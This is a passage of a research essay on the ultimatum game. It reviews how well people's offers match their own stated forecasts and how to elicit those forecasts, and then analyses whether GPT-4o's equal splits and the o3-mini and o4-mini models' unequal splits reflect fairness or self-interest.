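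Of the 170 offers, 75 were above the proposer's believed minimum, 59 were equal to it and 36 were below it. Fifteen proposers offered less than their believed minimum at least once, and one did so in every round. On average, the believed minimum was 38.7% of the sum and the offer was 40.5%.

A single minimum isn't enough to work out a proposer's best response, so we can't count the 75 high offers as fair and the 36 low ones as mistakes on that basis. Suppose a proposer thinks 60% of responders would accept a tenth of the sum and the rest would insist on half. The average minimum is 26%, but a selfish proposer should offer 10%, which earns 54% of the sum on average, compared with 50% for an even split. If a proposer instead thinks responders' minimums are evenly spread between 20% and 40%, the average is 30%, but the offer that earns the most is 40%, because everyone would accept it.

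Wells and Rand (2013), in *Strategic Self-Interest Can Explain Seemingly 'Fair' Offers in the Ultimatum Game*, favour a selfish explanation for fair offers. The Israeli data cannot confirm or rule it out, because the researchers did not ask participants how likely each offer was to be accepted.

After a rejection, proposers' next offer was higher than after an acceptance, by about 6% of the sum, yet the minimum they believed responders would accept did not rise. The researchers suggest that rejection may have convinced proposers that responders varied more than they had thought, without changing their view of the average. Forecasts of rejection for each possible offer could have shown this change. Alternatively, the minimum that proposers stated may have had little to do with the expectation that guided their offers.

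The first round points to the same gap. Average offers fell from 45.7% of the sum in round one to 40% in round two, after responders had accepted 29 of the first 34 offers. Proposers seemed to have learned that they could offer less, but the minimum they believed responders would accept rose slightly on average, from 38.9% to 40.3%.

### Could any forecast explain the offers?

Castillo and colleagues tested whether any reasonable belief could explain the choices of 83 students from economics courses at Georgetown University, who played nine ultimatum games as both proposer and responder. Giving the responder one dollar cost the proposer between 20 cents and $5, depending on the game.

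Their test checks whether a proposer's choices contradict each other. For example, suppose a proposer has $36 to divide, and each dollar given costs a dollar. The proposer keeps $6 and gives $30. In another game, the same proposer starts with $24, and each dollar given costs only 33 cents. The proposer now keeps $22 and gives $6.

In the $36 game, the proposer could have kept $26 and given $10, leaving each player $4 better off than the choice in the $24 game did. In the $24 game, the proposer could have kept $12 and given $36, leaving each player $6 better off than the choice in the $36 game did. Each choice therefore implies that the proposer prefers it to the other.

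This reasoning assumes that the proposer prefers a change that benefits both players equally, and believes that such a change never makes the responder less likely to accept. If both assumptions hold, no forecast can justify both choices.

Of the 83 students, 69 never contradicted themselves and nine did so only negligibly. Together they make up 94% of the sample. The test was demanding, since about 90% of simulated proposers who chose at random contradicted themselves, as did 81% of those whose choices were drawn from the students' actual offers.

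The 94% shows that people's offers are orderly, but it does not measure how often they act on their own forecasts. Castillo and colleagues asked about beliefs separately and found that 81% of subjects expected responders to behave in line with the theory. When subjects were paid for accuracy, the figure was 75%.

### How often people act on their forecasts in other games

Economists have measured how often people best respond to their stated beliefs in many other games, mostly ones in which two players choose at the same time. In *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 games once each, with three options per player. Subjects also stated which options they expected their opponents to choose. On average, they failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games.

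Other experiments have found more consistency. Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, collected consistency rates from seven papers, ranging from 52% to 89%. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) found a rate of 75% when players met repeatedly in games with two options. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games*, used games with three options and found slightly more consistency in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Manski and Neri (2013) found the highest rate and Ivanov (2011) one of the lowest, both in games with two options.

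Chance alone produces a higher rate in games with fewer options, so the last column of the table puts each result on a scale from chance (0%) to perfect consistency (100%).

| Study | Options | Best-response rate | Rate by chance | Distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, beliefs asked first | 3 | 59% | 33% | 39% |
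| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 3 | 69% | 33% | 54% |
| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 65% | 33% | 48% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |
| Ivanov, two-option games | 2 | 57% | 50% | 14% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 58% |

Stated beliefs are still informative at these rates. Bellemare and colleagues note that Nyarko and Schotter's subjects were more likely to best-respond to their stated beliefs than to beliefs an analyst inferred from past play.

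### Why people depart from their own forecasts

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker argue that people see a game differently when choosing than when forecasting. Their subjects showed deeper strategic thinking in their stated beliefs than in their choices. If the same is true in the ultimatum game, a proposer might offer half without much thought, then forecast carefully only because a researcher asked. The excess offer would then reflect this difference in thinking, which the analyst could mistake for fairness.

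Wolff and Folli offer another explanation, that people are uncertain about their own beliefs. In their main experiment, 55 participants faced 24 tasks with four labelled boxes. They earned 7 euros if their box differed from the one chosen by a randomly selected participant in an earlier study. The best response was the box they thought that person was least likely to have chosen. Before choosing, they saw anywhere from none to all of the 360 earlier choices. Afterwards they stated the probability that the other person had chosen each box, and the researchers paid them for accuracy.

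When a stated forecast had a single best response, participants chose it 68.4% of the time. The researchers were surprised that showing people more of the earlier choices did not make them more consistent overall. More information made participants more consistent when it favoured the same box as their forecast, and less consistent when it favoured a different one. Wolff and Folli infer that information which contradicts people's prior beliefs can leave them less certain.

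They explain this with a model in which a person draws a belief at random from a range of possibilities each time they choose or report, rather than holding one fixed belief. Suppose there are two options, and each draw favours the wrong one 20% of the time. The choice and the forecast then agree if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the observed consistency is only 68%, even though the person always follows the belief they have just drawn.

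In another experiment, the researchers asked for the same forecast twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information in between. Participants often gave different answers, as the model predicts. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's explanation could also be true, because random variation between answers doesn't rule out a systematic difference between choosing and forecasting.

In the ultimatum game, if proposers only draw varying beliefs from the same range, some will offer more than their stated forecast justifies and others less. If they instead think differently when they forecast than when they choose an offer, their offers could all differ from what their forecasts justify in the same direction, as they would if the proposers valued fairness.

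### Which human rate to compare a model with

An AI agent is best compared with people who played the same game, chose from the same offers and answered the same questions. For the two-option ultimatum games that Lu and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, those are the people at Tilburg University who had played them before. Bellemare and colleagues used the Dutch panel's forecasts to estimate preferences and did not count how many proposers made their payoff-maximising offer, so the panel provides no rate to compare with an AI agent's.

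Without matching human data, a reasonable rough standard for consistency is about two thirds for games with three or four options and about three quarters for games with two, both about halfway between chance and perfect consistency. Individual results vary so much that a model scoring 60% or 80% would not be clearly different from people. The 94% from Castillo and colleagues is the wrong standard because it counts proposers whose choices fit some possible forecast, even if they didn't hold it.

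An analyst should not treat every deviation from the best response to a player's own forecast as evidence of fairness. Wolff and Folli's participants played against recorded choices, so they had no partner to be fair to, but they still deviated almost a third of the time. An agent that deviates about as often may only be as unreliable as a person, unless its deviations are mostly generous and remain so when the researcher asks it to forecast rejection instead of acceptance.

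Wolff and Folli's repeated question also suggests a benchmark that needs no human data. A researcher can ask an agent for its forecast in two separate runs and count how often both forecasts have the same best response. If the agent's offers are best responses to its forecasts about as often, unstable forecasts are enough to explain the mismatches between offers and forecasts.

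## How should the forecast be asked for?

The test needs the expectation that guided the agent's offer, even if the agent could forecast more accurately by thinking harder. A good method elicits that expectation without changing it or the offer. The Dutch proposers' forecasts depended on whether they were asked about acceptance or rejection, and several other details of the method can matter too.

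### Paying for accuracy

Economists often pay people for accurate forecasts, using a formula called a scoring rule. Suppose a proposer reports a probability q that the responder will accept, and can earn up to 1 euro for the report. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the proposer receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the responder accepts and 1 − q² if the responder rejects. If the proposer really believes the probability is p, the expected payment is

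p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²]

which simplifies to

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The proposer controls only q, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when q equals p and reduces the payment otherwise, so an honest report pays best. The economist Paul Healy calls a rule with this property "strictly proper" in his lecture slides *Beliefs*. However, the incentive is weak, because misreporting by 10 percentage points costs the proposer an average of one cent out of a possible euro.

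The proof also assumes that the proposer is risk-neutral. A proposer with the square-root utility function who believes the probability is 0.80 does best by reporting about 0.74, which pays less after an acceptance but more after a rejection. To avoid this problem, economists developed the binarized scoring rule, which uses the same formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the highest overall chance of winning then does best by reporting their true belief.

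Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a randomly selected urn was red, then asked them to report that probability. When the probability was 0.80, a student who reported it honestly had a 96% chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.70 instead changed these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall.

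When students could see such numbers, 41.5% of their reports were false. If the true probability wasn't 50%, just over half of the false reports fell between the truth and 50%. Among students told only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, 21.7% of reports were false, with no pull towards the centre. When the researchers dropped the forecasting question and let people choose between the pairs of chances, most failed to choose the best one. So the incentives seem to cause the distortion. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a 2024 review by the same economists, concludes that the most popular paid methods discourage honest reports.

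A pull towards 50% in the stated probabilities would tend to make fair offers look more generous than they are. If every probability moves the same fraction of the way to 50%, the believed acceptance curve changes from q(x) to a × q(x) + b, where a and b are positive, and the expected payoff changes from π(x) to a × π(x) + b × (S − x). The second term shrinks as the offer x rises, so the distortion can lower the payoff-maximising offer but never raise it.

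A small distortion in the forecasts can change which offer appears best. Suppose Agent A forecasts a 0.81 chance that 40 euros will be accepted and a 0.98 chance for 50, which makes the even split its best offer. Moving all its forecasts a tenth of the way to 50% changes these to 0.779 and 0.932. A's expected earnings are then 46.74 euros from offering 40 and 46.60 from offering 50, so a purely selfish even split appears to be 10 euros more than the best offer.

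### Is an unpaid question good enough?

Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief Elicitation*, compared an unpaid question with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. The paid forecasts predicted people's own choices better but were no more accurate about the other player. With payment, the probabilities a person gave for an event and its opposite also came no closer to adding up to 100%. The working-paper version reports no differences among the five paid methods.

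This result suggests that payment is unnecessary for most purposes. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021) reviews the literature and concludes that unpaid questions do about as well as rather complex paid ones. But payment did help with the link between forecasts and choices, which the fairness test depends on.

Paying for accuracy doesn't remove every motive for misreporting. Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue, in *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, asked people about other people's giving. People who had not donated reported that giving was rare, which made their own behaviour look normal, and a simple payment for accuracy did not reduce this bias.

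Paying for forecasts can also lead people to hedge, which means using the forecast to insure themselves against a bad result in the game. Suppose Agent B offers 20 euros, believes the responder has a 0.85 chance of accepting, and can earn up to 10 euros for its forecast under the quadratic rule. An honest report pays 9.78 euros if the responder accepts and 2.78 if the responder rejects. A report of 0.50 pays 7.50 either way. If B is risk-averse, it may falsely report 0.50 because that report pays more when the offer is rejected and earns nothing.

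Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, proposed paying for either the game or the forecast, chosen at random, so that nobody can hedge by using one payment to insure the other. They compared this design with the usual one, which pays for both, in a game where the first player decides whether to trust the second, and found no sign of hedging under either. The published version is more cautious, reporting that many people do hedge when the opportunity is obvious and the incentive is strong.

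### What a promised payment means to a language model

A language model can't spend money, so a promised payment can affect its answer only as part of the prompt's text. The model may have learned from human writing that people take more care when they are paid for accuracy, or it may treat the points as a goal and try to calculate which report would score best. A capable model should find the algebra easier than the Pittsburgh students did, but it might also imitate a typical participant and shift its report towards 50%.

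Researchers can check for such effects with the Pittsburgh method. They could tell a model that 80 of 100 earlier responders accepted an offer of 30 euros, then ask for the probability that a randomly chosen one of them accepted it. If the model answers 80% without a promised payment but 70% after reading the payment formula, they should leave the formula out. This would test only how the model reports a probability that the prompt has given it.

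Promising payment also suggests to the model that earning money matters, which could make its offer more selfish if it makes that offer later in the same conversation. A sensible default is therefore to ask for the model's honest estimate without promising payment, and to test payment as a variation. Developers could make a scoring rule a real incentive by using it as the reward in training, but training might change the model whose offers they wanted to explain.

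### Before the offer or after it

Asking for the forecast before the offer might change the offer. A proposer who has just estimated the chance of rejection for every offer may start to calculate instead of splitting the money without much thought. Blanco and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found mixed evidence of such effects. In one experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, people who had to state their beliefs defected more often. A later study failed to replicate the experiment's findings, and several others found that asking for beliefs did not significantly change choices.

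Asking afterwards has the opposite problem, because people may adjust their forecast to justify what they did. Bauer and Wolff (2018) studied this in *Biases in Beliefs* with a box game like Wolff and Folli's, except that participants played each other and both won 7 euros if they chose different boxes. Concern for fairness therefore gave them no reason to depart from the best response.

The researchers analysed 145 people who played 24 rounds and stated a forecast after each choice. Some forecast their opponent's choice, some the choice of a participant who wasn't their opponent, and some the choices of all the other participants. Opponents were chosen at random, so all three questions should have produced the same forecasts. But people's choices were best responses to their forecasts 72% of the time when the question was about the opponent, 56% when it was about another individual, and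 50% when it was about all the other participants.

Bauer and Wolff attribute these differences to two biases. People tend to expect others to act as they do, which in this game makes their own choice look like a mistake. When the question is about their opponent, they also tend to revise the forecast so that their choice makes sense. To test this explanation, the researchers had another group forecast before choosing. When asked about their opponent, this group put about 4 percentage points more probability on the box they went on to choose than people who forecast after choosing put on theirs. The group that forecast first chose a best response 57% of the time, so forecasting first did not seem to make people unusually strategic.

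In the ultimatum game, the same kind of revision would hide intrinsic fairness. A proposer who offers half because it is fair could afterwards report that responders would have rejected anything less, and self-interest would then seem enough to explain the offer. The Dutch proposers stated their forecasts after making their offers, so some may have been revised in this way. Such revision also complicates the case for payment, because when a forecast predicts a person's choice well, the person may have fitted it to the choice.

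### Separate conversations

If a conversation already includes an offer of 50, a language model may produce a forecast that fits the offer, as a person might. With a model, unlike with a person, a researcher can avoid this by copying the conversation after the model has received the rules of the game, then asking for an offer in one copy and a forecast in the other. Neither answer can influence the other, and the model can't hedge between them.

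One drawback is that the model may treat the two requests as different problems. It might answer the forecasting question by recalling published results about how often people reject low offers, but choose its offer by doing what proposers usually do, without estimating anything. A mismatch would then show that the offer didn't follow from the forecast, but the reason could be habit rather than a concern for fairness. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the two prompts identical up to the final question, so that the forecasting prompt also addresses the model as a proposer about to make an offer, not as an expert on economic experiments.

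Separate conversations also prevent the researcher from matching a particular forecast to a particular offer. Suppose a model gives A's forecast in half its runs and B's in the other half, and it always makes the payoff-maximising offer, which is 40 with A's forecast and 20 with B's. In a shared conversation, its hit rate would be 100%. In separate conversations, the forecasts and offers would be the same, but comparing every offer with every forecast would give a hit rate of only 50%. The average excess offer would still be correct, because it is the average offer minus the average payoff-maximising offer.

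Extra runs are usually cheap, so researchers can use all three arrangements. If a model offers less when it forecasts first than when it makes offers in a separate conversation, the forecast question is probably changing its offers. If forecasts made after an offer justify that offer better than separate forecasts do, the model is probably fitting its forecasts to its offers. If all three arrangements give similar results, question order is unlikely to explain those results.

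### One partner or many

Bauer and Wolff recommended asking people about their opponent before they choose. The published version of their study, Folli and Wolff's *Biases in Belief Reports* (2022), instead recommends asking about unrelated people or the whole population in games where matching the opponent's choice pays badly. A further experiment with 222 people had shown that asking about an opponent does not prevent people from expecting others to act as they do. Folli and Wolff therefore think that, in such games, answers about an opponent are distorted first by this expectation and then by people's attempts to justify their own choice.

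Neither recommendation transfers directly to the ultimatum game, because proposers choose how much to offer and responders choose whether to accept. A proposer may still predict responders' choices from its own reactions, for example expecting them to reject 20 euros because it would. If that expectation also guided the offer, the forecast should include it.

Asking what share of responders would accept an offer can be ambiguous. Suppose a proposer thinks there is a 60% chance that nine in ten responders would accept 20 euros, and a 40% chance that only four in ten would. The proposer could reasonably answer with the most likely share, which is 90%. But the payoff should be calculated from the probability that a randomly chosen responder will accept, which is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. Asking about one randomly chosen responder avoids the ambiguity.

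The offer prompt and the forecast prompt should describe the partner in the same words. If the offer prompt says that the partner is "another participant" and the forecast prompt asks about "100 people", the two may refer to different groups, since a language model might take the participant to be another AI system.

### Numbers, ranges and noise

A model can state in one answer how likely it thinks its partner is to accept each possible offer, but it may then produce a tidy series of numbers without considering each offer. Asking about each offer separately avoids this, though each answer will have its own random error.

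These errors don't cancel out, because choosing the highest expected payoff tends to select offers whose chances of acceptance the agent has overstated. Suppose offers of 40 and 50 euros each have a true expected payoff of 45 euros, but independent random errors make each appear to be worth either 40 or 50, with equal probability. An agent that offers 50 loses nothing, but in one case out of four its offer will appear to be worth 10 euros less than the alternative, so its measured loss will average 2.50 euros.

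Averaging repeated answers before looking for the best offer reduces this bias. But if the model's expectation really changes between runs, averaging tends to understate the loss, as with the pooled forecasts of A and B. If the changes are only noise, calculating the loss run by run tends to overstate it. When a model always makes the same offer, the researcher can calculate the loss both ways and report a range.

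It may also matter whether the forecast is requested as a count or a probability. Researchers often ask how many people out of 100 would do something, because there is evidence that people understand counts better than probabilities. This may not be true of language models, so it is worth asking them for both. If the two answers differ, at least one is a poor measure of what the model expects.

Sometimes a range is enough. *Simple Belief Elicitation* (Schlag and Tremewan, 2020) presents a method that gives upper and lower limits for a person's belief instead of a single number, and people found it easier to understand than a popular alternative. If A's and B's forecasts could each be off by up to 5 percentage points either way, B's offer of 20 would still be worth at least 64 euros and an even split at most 50, so B's excess offer would remain. A's offer of 40 might be worth only 48, so an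 even split could be its best offer.

### Inferring the forecast from choices

Researchers can offer the agent a series of bets instead of asking for a number. Molnár and Heintz did this with 117 people, most of them students, in *Beliefs about people's prosociality*. One player, the allocator, chose between two ways to divide money, such as 700 units for themselves and 200 for the recipient, or 600 each. The recipient could accept the allocator's choice or take a sure amount instead. Allocators did not know about the sure amount, and their payoff was the same if the recipient took it. The recipient's decision therefore depended on what they expected the allocator to do, and they did not have to consider whether the allocator would lose money.

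Each recipient faced 20 different sure amounts for each pair of divisions. Someone who accepts the allocator's choice when the sure amount is low will switch to the sure amount at some point, S. At that point the two are worth the same, so

probability of the larger transfer = [U(S) − U(low)] / [U(high) − U(low)]

where U is the utility of an amount of money. A risk-neutral recipient who could receive either 300 or 700 units, and switches at 360, must think the larger transfer has a probability of 60/400, or 15%. The researchers used a separate lottery task to adjust for risk aversion. Recipients' choices were orderly, with fewer than one inconsistent choice in every 20 on average.

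After these choices, the researchers asked everyone how many people out of 100 would choose each division. To avoid hedging, they did not pay for accuracy. People whose bets implied more generous allocators also tended to state higher estimates of generosity, but the correlations were modest, between 0.34 and 0.45. People were also more pessimistic about others in their stated estimates than in their bets. This may mean that people reason differently when they state a forecast, although each bet was about one person and the stated estimate was about 100.

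For the ultimatum game, a researcher could let an agent choose between two bets that each pay 10 euros. One pays if a responder in somebody else's game accepts an offer of 20, and the other pays with a known probability. If the agent prefers the second bet only when its probability is above 60%, it must think the responder has about a 60% chance of accepting. Because the prizes are the same, the researcher doesn't need to measure the agent's attitude to risk. The method does assume that the agent wants the prize, which is uncertain for a language model. If a model's choices show no clear switching point, they don't provide a usable forecast.

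If the bets and the stated forecasts disagree, the researcher should check whether the disagreement changes the best offer. Pessimism that reduces every acceptance probability by the same proportion doesn't change it, because every offer's expected payoff falls by that proportion too. Pessimism only about low offers can make a fair offer look like the best response when the agent's bets imply that a lower offer would have earned more.

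## What happens when language models give both an offer and a forecast?

Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an offer and a forecast in the same reply. They copied the Tilburg experiment, so the model's answers can be compared with human answers to nearly the same questions. Neither study reports the break-even test for the plain model or for people, but both include the averages needed to calculate it.

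### One experiment, run on people and on a model

At Tilburg, van Leeuwen and colleagues presented all 18 situations, including the six ultimatum games, in random order. In each game, participants said what they would do as proposer and responder, then estimated what percentage of the others in the lab would make each choice. The researchers paid them for their choices in one randomly chosen situation and, under a quadratic scoring rule, for accurate forecasts in another. This gave participants little opportunity to hedge. They earned an average of €18.80 for about an hour.

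An equal split gave both players 50 points, and a rejected unequal split left both with 10.

Lu and colleagues kept this structure but asked GPT-4o to reply with four numbers on a single line: its choice as proposer, its choice as responder, the percentage of others it expected to offer the equal split, and the percentage it expected to accept the unequal one. The offer therefore came before the forecast, in the same conversation.

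GPT-4o's instructions also differed from those for the human participants. They told it to make the decisions it thought would maximise its points, which could replace the motive that the test is meant to detect. They included two sample answers, which put the chance of acceptance at 50% and 40% and may have influenced the forecasts.

The instruction to maximise points does not seem to have caused the equal splits. GPT-4o offered an equal split every time under the original human instructions, which lack that sentence, and 96% of the time under the adapted instructions. Its average forecast of acceptance was almost the same, at 0.62 under the original instructions and 0.63 under the adapted ones.

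### GPT-4o's equal splits cost it little

The table applies the break-even test to GPT-4o's average forecasts. The last column shows how often a purely selfish player with those forecasts would choose the equal split if it made random mistakes, according to the logit model with a noise level of 5 points.

| Unequal split (proposer / responder) | Break-even probability | GPT-4o's average forecast of acceptance | Expected payoff from unequal split | GPT-4o chose equal split | Selfish, noisy player would choose equal split |
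|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 46.0 | 100% | 69% |
| 65 / 35 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 49.1 | 96% | 55% |
| 70 / 30 | 0.67 | 0.69 | **51.4** | 100% | 43% |
| 75 / 25 | 0.62 | 0.66 | **52.9** | 94% | 36% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.57 | 0.61 | **52.7** | 94% | 37% |
| 85 / 15 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 37.0 | 92% | 93% |

The equal split earns the most on average in the first two games and the last one. In the other three, shown in bold, the unequal split would earn more on average, but only by 1.4 to 2.9 points. GPT-4o's offers are therefore much weaker evidence of intrinsic fairness than the 96% rate suggests.

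Mild risk aversion would be enough to explain the equal splits in all six games. With the family of utility functions used earlier, a selfish player with GPT-4o's average forecasts would always choose the equal split if r were above about 0.23, close to the level Agent A needed to offer half. This explanation is plausible because *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a slightly later version of GPT-4o was more risk-averse than people in a game about opening boxes, one of which hides a bomb.

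However, GPT-4o's offers hardly change with its forecasts. Its average forecast drops from 0.61 in the 80/20 game to 0.36 in the 85/15 game, and the equal split goes from slightly worse than the unequal one to 13 points better. A proposer guided by these forecasts should have offered the equal split more often in the 85/15 game, but GPT-4o offered it slightly less often there than in any other game.

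Random mistakes don't explain the pattern either. A selfish player that often makes mistakes when the stakes are small should choose each option about half the time when the two are worth nearly the same. GPT-4o looks more like it was following a fixed rule, since it chose the equal split almost every time, whether that was worth slightly more, slightly less or much more than the other option.

The pattern also held at much higher stakes. Lu and colleagues raised the hypothetical value of a point from 50 cents to $50 and then to $5,000. At both higher values, the average forecast exceeded the break-even probability in the same three games, and GPT-4o still chose the equal split at least 94% of the time overall.

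Lu and colleagues describe a different mismatch, between what a model does and what it expects others to do, which they call belief-action inconsistency. GPT-4o almost always offered the equal split but expected only 61% of other proposers to do so. It accepted the unequal split 92% of the time but expected only 63% of others to accept it. People's forecasts were much closer to their own behaviour. This mismatch does not show that GPT-4o failed to choose a best response, because a proposer can believe without contradiction that others are less generous or less tolerant than it is.

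### People gave up more for an equal split

Only about half of the people at Tilburg offered the equal split, but their offers are harder to explain by fear of rejection than GPT-4o's, because they were much more confident that responders would accept the unequal split. The averages below cover all 136 people. Lu and colleagues say they cover 112, but that is the size of the smaller sample that van Leeuwen and colleagues used to describe individual preferences.

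| Unequal split (proposer / responder) | Break-even probability | People's average forecast of acceptance | Expected payoff from unequal split | People who chose equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 55.5 | 49% |
| 65 / 35 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 58.4 | 52% |
| 70 / 30 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 62.2 | 46% |
| 75 / 25 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 64.0 | 43% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 65.3 | 60% |
| 85 / 15 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 64.0 | 60% |

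The average forecast is above the break-even probability in every game, so someone who held that forecast and chose the equal split would give up between 5.5 and 15.3 points. The average forecasts are also above the break-even probabilities for a selfish player with square-root utility, which are higher. Moderate risk aversion is therefore not enough to explain why a person with average forecasts would split equally, though some people may have been more risk-averse or more pessimistic.

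In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a risk-neutral person with these average forecasts would choose the equal split in all six games if β, which measures dislike of being ahead, were above about 0.35. Van Leeuwen and colleagues' estimates of β have a median of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.38 across people, so a population like theirs would include many people on each side of that threshold. This fits the roughly even division between equal and unequal offers.

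When we consider forecasts as well as offers, a typical equal split from a person is stronger evidence of a concern for fairness than one from GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o seems nearly twice as fair as people based on offers alone.

### How much the averages can hide

Because a probability can't be higher than 1, an average forecast limits how many individual forecasts can be low. It can't show whether the people who chose the equal split were also the ones who expected rejection. In the 80/20 game at Tilburg, the average forecast was 0.79, so at least 51% of people must have given forecasts above the break-even probability. Since 60% of people offered the equal split, at least 11% must have offered it and also given a forecast above break-even.

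That is the largest mismatch the human averages guarantee in any game. In the 75/25 and 85/15 games, the averages guarantee none, because everyone who offered the equal split could have been pessimistic. The real number of mismatches was probably much higher, but calculating it would require each person's forecasts.

GPT-4o's averages are compatible with an even wider range of hit rates, from 0% to 93% in the 70/30 game. The rate would be 0% if every forecast was 0.69, because every equal split would then be a miss. It would be 93% if GPT-4o forecast certain acceptance 7% of the time and a probability just below break-even the rest of the time.

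The payoff GPT-4o gave up is less uncertain. It always offered the equal split in the 70/30 game, and averaging the forecasts can't overstate the loss when every offer is the same. Its average loss was therefore at least the 1.4 points calculated from its average forecast. The loss could have been larger if the forecasts varied between runs, and there are signs that they did.

### Forecasts that follow the model's own answer

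GPT-4o's forecast of how others would respond seems to depend on how it had just said it would respond. It accepted the 80/20 split in 96% of runs but the 85/15 split in only 54%, and its average forecast dropped at the same point.

This is clearer in one of the prompt variations, where Lu and colleagues added an instruction not to be purely self-interested and to consider whether an action would lead to good outcomes if the other participant acted the same way. GPT-4o's acceptance of the 75/25 split fell from 100% to 20%, and its average forecast of others' acceptance rate fell from 0.66 to 0.39. It never accepted the 85/15 split, for which it forecast an acceptance rate of 0.30.

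The model's offers remained almost entirely equal, but its new forecasts changed the test's result. The average forecast was now below the break-even probability in all six games, though only slightly in the 70/30 game. The model therefore appears to make equal offers for purely selfish reasons, even though it had been told not to be purely selfish.

A different instruction, to act as "a purely self-interested participant" and earn as many points as possible, lowered the share of equal splits from 96% to 85%. The share fell most in the 80/20 game, to 58%. Yet the average forecast there was 0.54, slightly below the break-even probability of 0.57, so at that forecast the unequal split would earn less on average than the equal one. The runs that made unequal offers may have given higher forecasts, which could explain this result.

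The link between GPT-4o's responses and its forecasts has at least two possible explanations. The model may use its own reactions to predict those of other responders, and may have relied on the same prediction when choosing its offer. Or, because it writes its own response immediately before the forecast, it may pick a forecast that fits that response. In that case the forecast could not have influenced the offer, which came even earlier in the reply.

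Asking for the response and the forecast in separate conversations would help tell these explanations apart. If the forecasts no longer fell when the model's own acceptance rate did, the reply format would be the likely cause. Wang and colleagues also found that format can affect answers. Across four models and five decisions in economic games, replacing an open-ended answer with a list of options significantly changed the results in 55% of comparisons. Their list had 21 options, and a choice between only two might affect answers even more.

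### Generosity where nobody can refuse

The ultimatum offers don't show GPT-4o's motive clearly, but the other games in the same experiment include choices that fear of rejection cannot explain. In one prisoner's dilemma, the second player already knows that the first has cooperated. The second player can cooperate too, which gives each player 45 points, or defect, which gives the second player 90 and the first 10.

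The second player's decision settles the outcome, so that player needs no forecast to find the selfish choice. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time, despite the instruction to maximise its points. Cooperating meant giving up 45 points so that its partner would receive 35 more. Only 15% of people cooperated.

Lu and colleagues fitted one set of preference weights to all three types of game, so these choices strongly influence the estimated weights.

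| Estimated weight | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| α, dislike of being behind | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| β, dislike of being ahead | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| κ, Kantian concern | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| λ, noise in choices | 1.8 | 7.2 |

A β of 0.61 means that the fitted model would offer half no matter what it expected responders to do. That agrees with GPT-4o's offers, but it does not independently confirm a taste for fairness in the ultimatum game. The same estimate would also describe a model that follows the rule "cooperate when possible", which Lu and colleagues suggest as an explanation.

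The results under the original human instructions support their suspicion. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time with a partner who had already defected, compared with only 2% under the adapted instructions. In the game just described, cooperating after the partner defects would mean taking 10 points instead of 15 so that the partner could have 90 instead of 15. An inequality-averse player would never do this. An altruist might, but a stable altruistic preference should not disappear when the experimenter rewords the instructions.

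The coding of the answers may also have contributed. In all three games, the first player's cooperative choice was LEFT, which the model entered as 1, and the second player's choice to cooperate or accept was also coded as 1. A model that tended to answer 1 would therefore look generous in every game. Swapping the labels would be a simple way to test this.

### Reasoning models choose the unequal split

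Lu and colleagues gave the same tasks to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025 that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The models' results were almost the reverse of GPT-4o's. The equal split made up only 2% of o3-mini's offers and 1% of o4-mini's. Both models accepted every unequal split and expected nearly all other responders to accept as well, with average forecasts across the six games of 0.95 for o3-mini and 0.93 for o4-mini.

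These forecasts are far above the break-even probabilities, so the unequal split maximised expected payoff. In the 85/15 game, o3-mini's average forecast implies an expected payoff of 80.5 points from the unequal split, compared with 50 from the equal split.

The averages are much more informative here, because they are so close to 1 that only a small share of forecasts can have been below the break-even probability. The hit rate must have been at least 80% for o3-mini and 68% for o4-mini in every game, and was probably close to 100% for both.

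These matches don't rule out some taste for fairness. At each model's average forecast, o3-mini's offers require only that β be below about 0.44, and o4-mini's require only that it be below about 0.37. Both limits are higher than the β estimated for people at Tilburg.

o3-mini and o4-mini may have offered less than GPT-4o because they followed the instruction to maximise points and GPT-4o did not. Researchers would need to test them with instructions that leave out this goal to learn whether they would choose selfish offers on their own. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ from GPT-4o in their training as well, and GPT-4o had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

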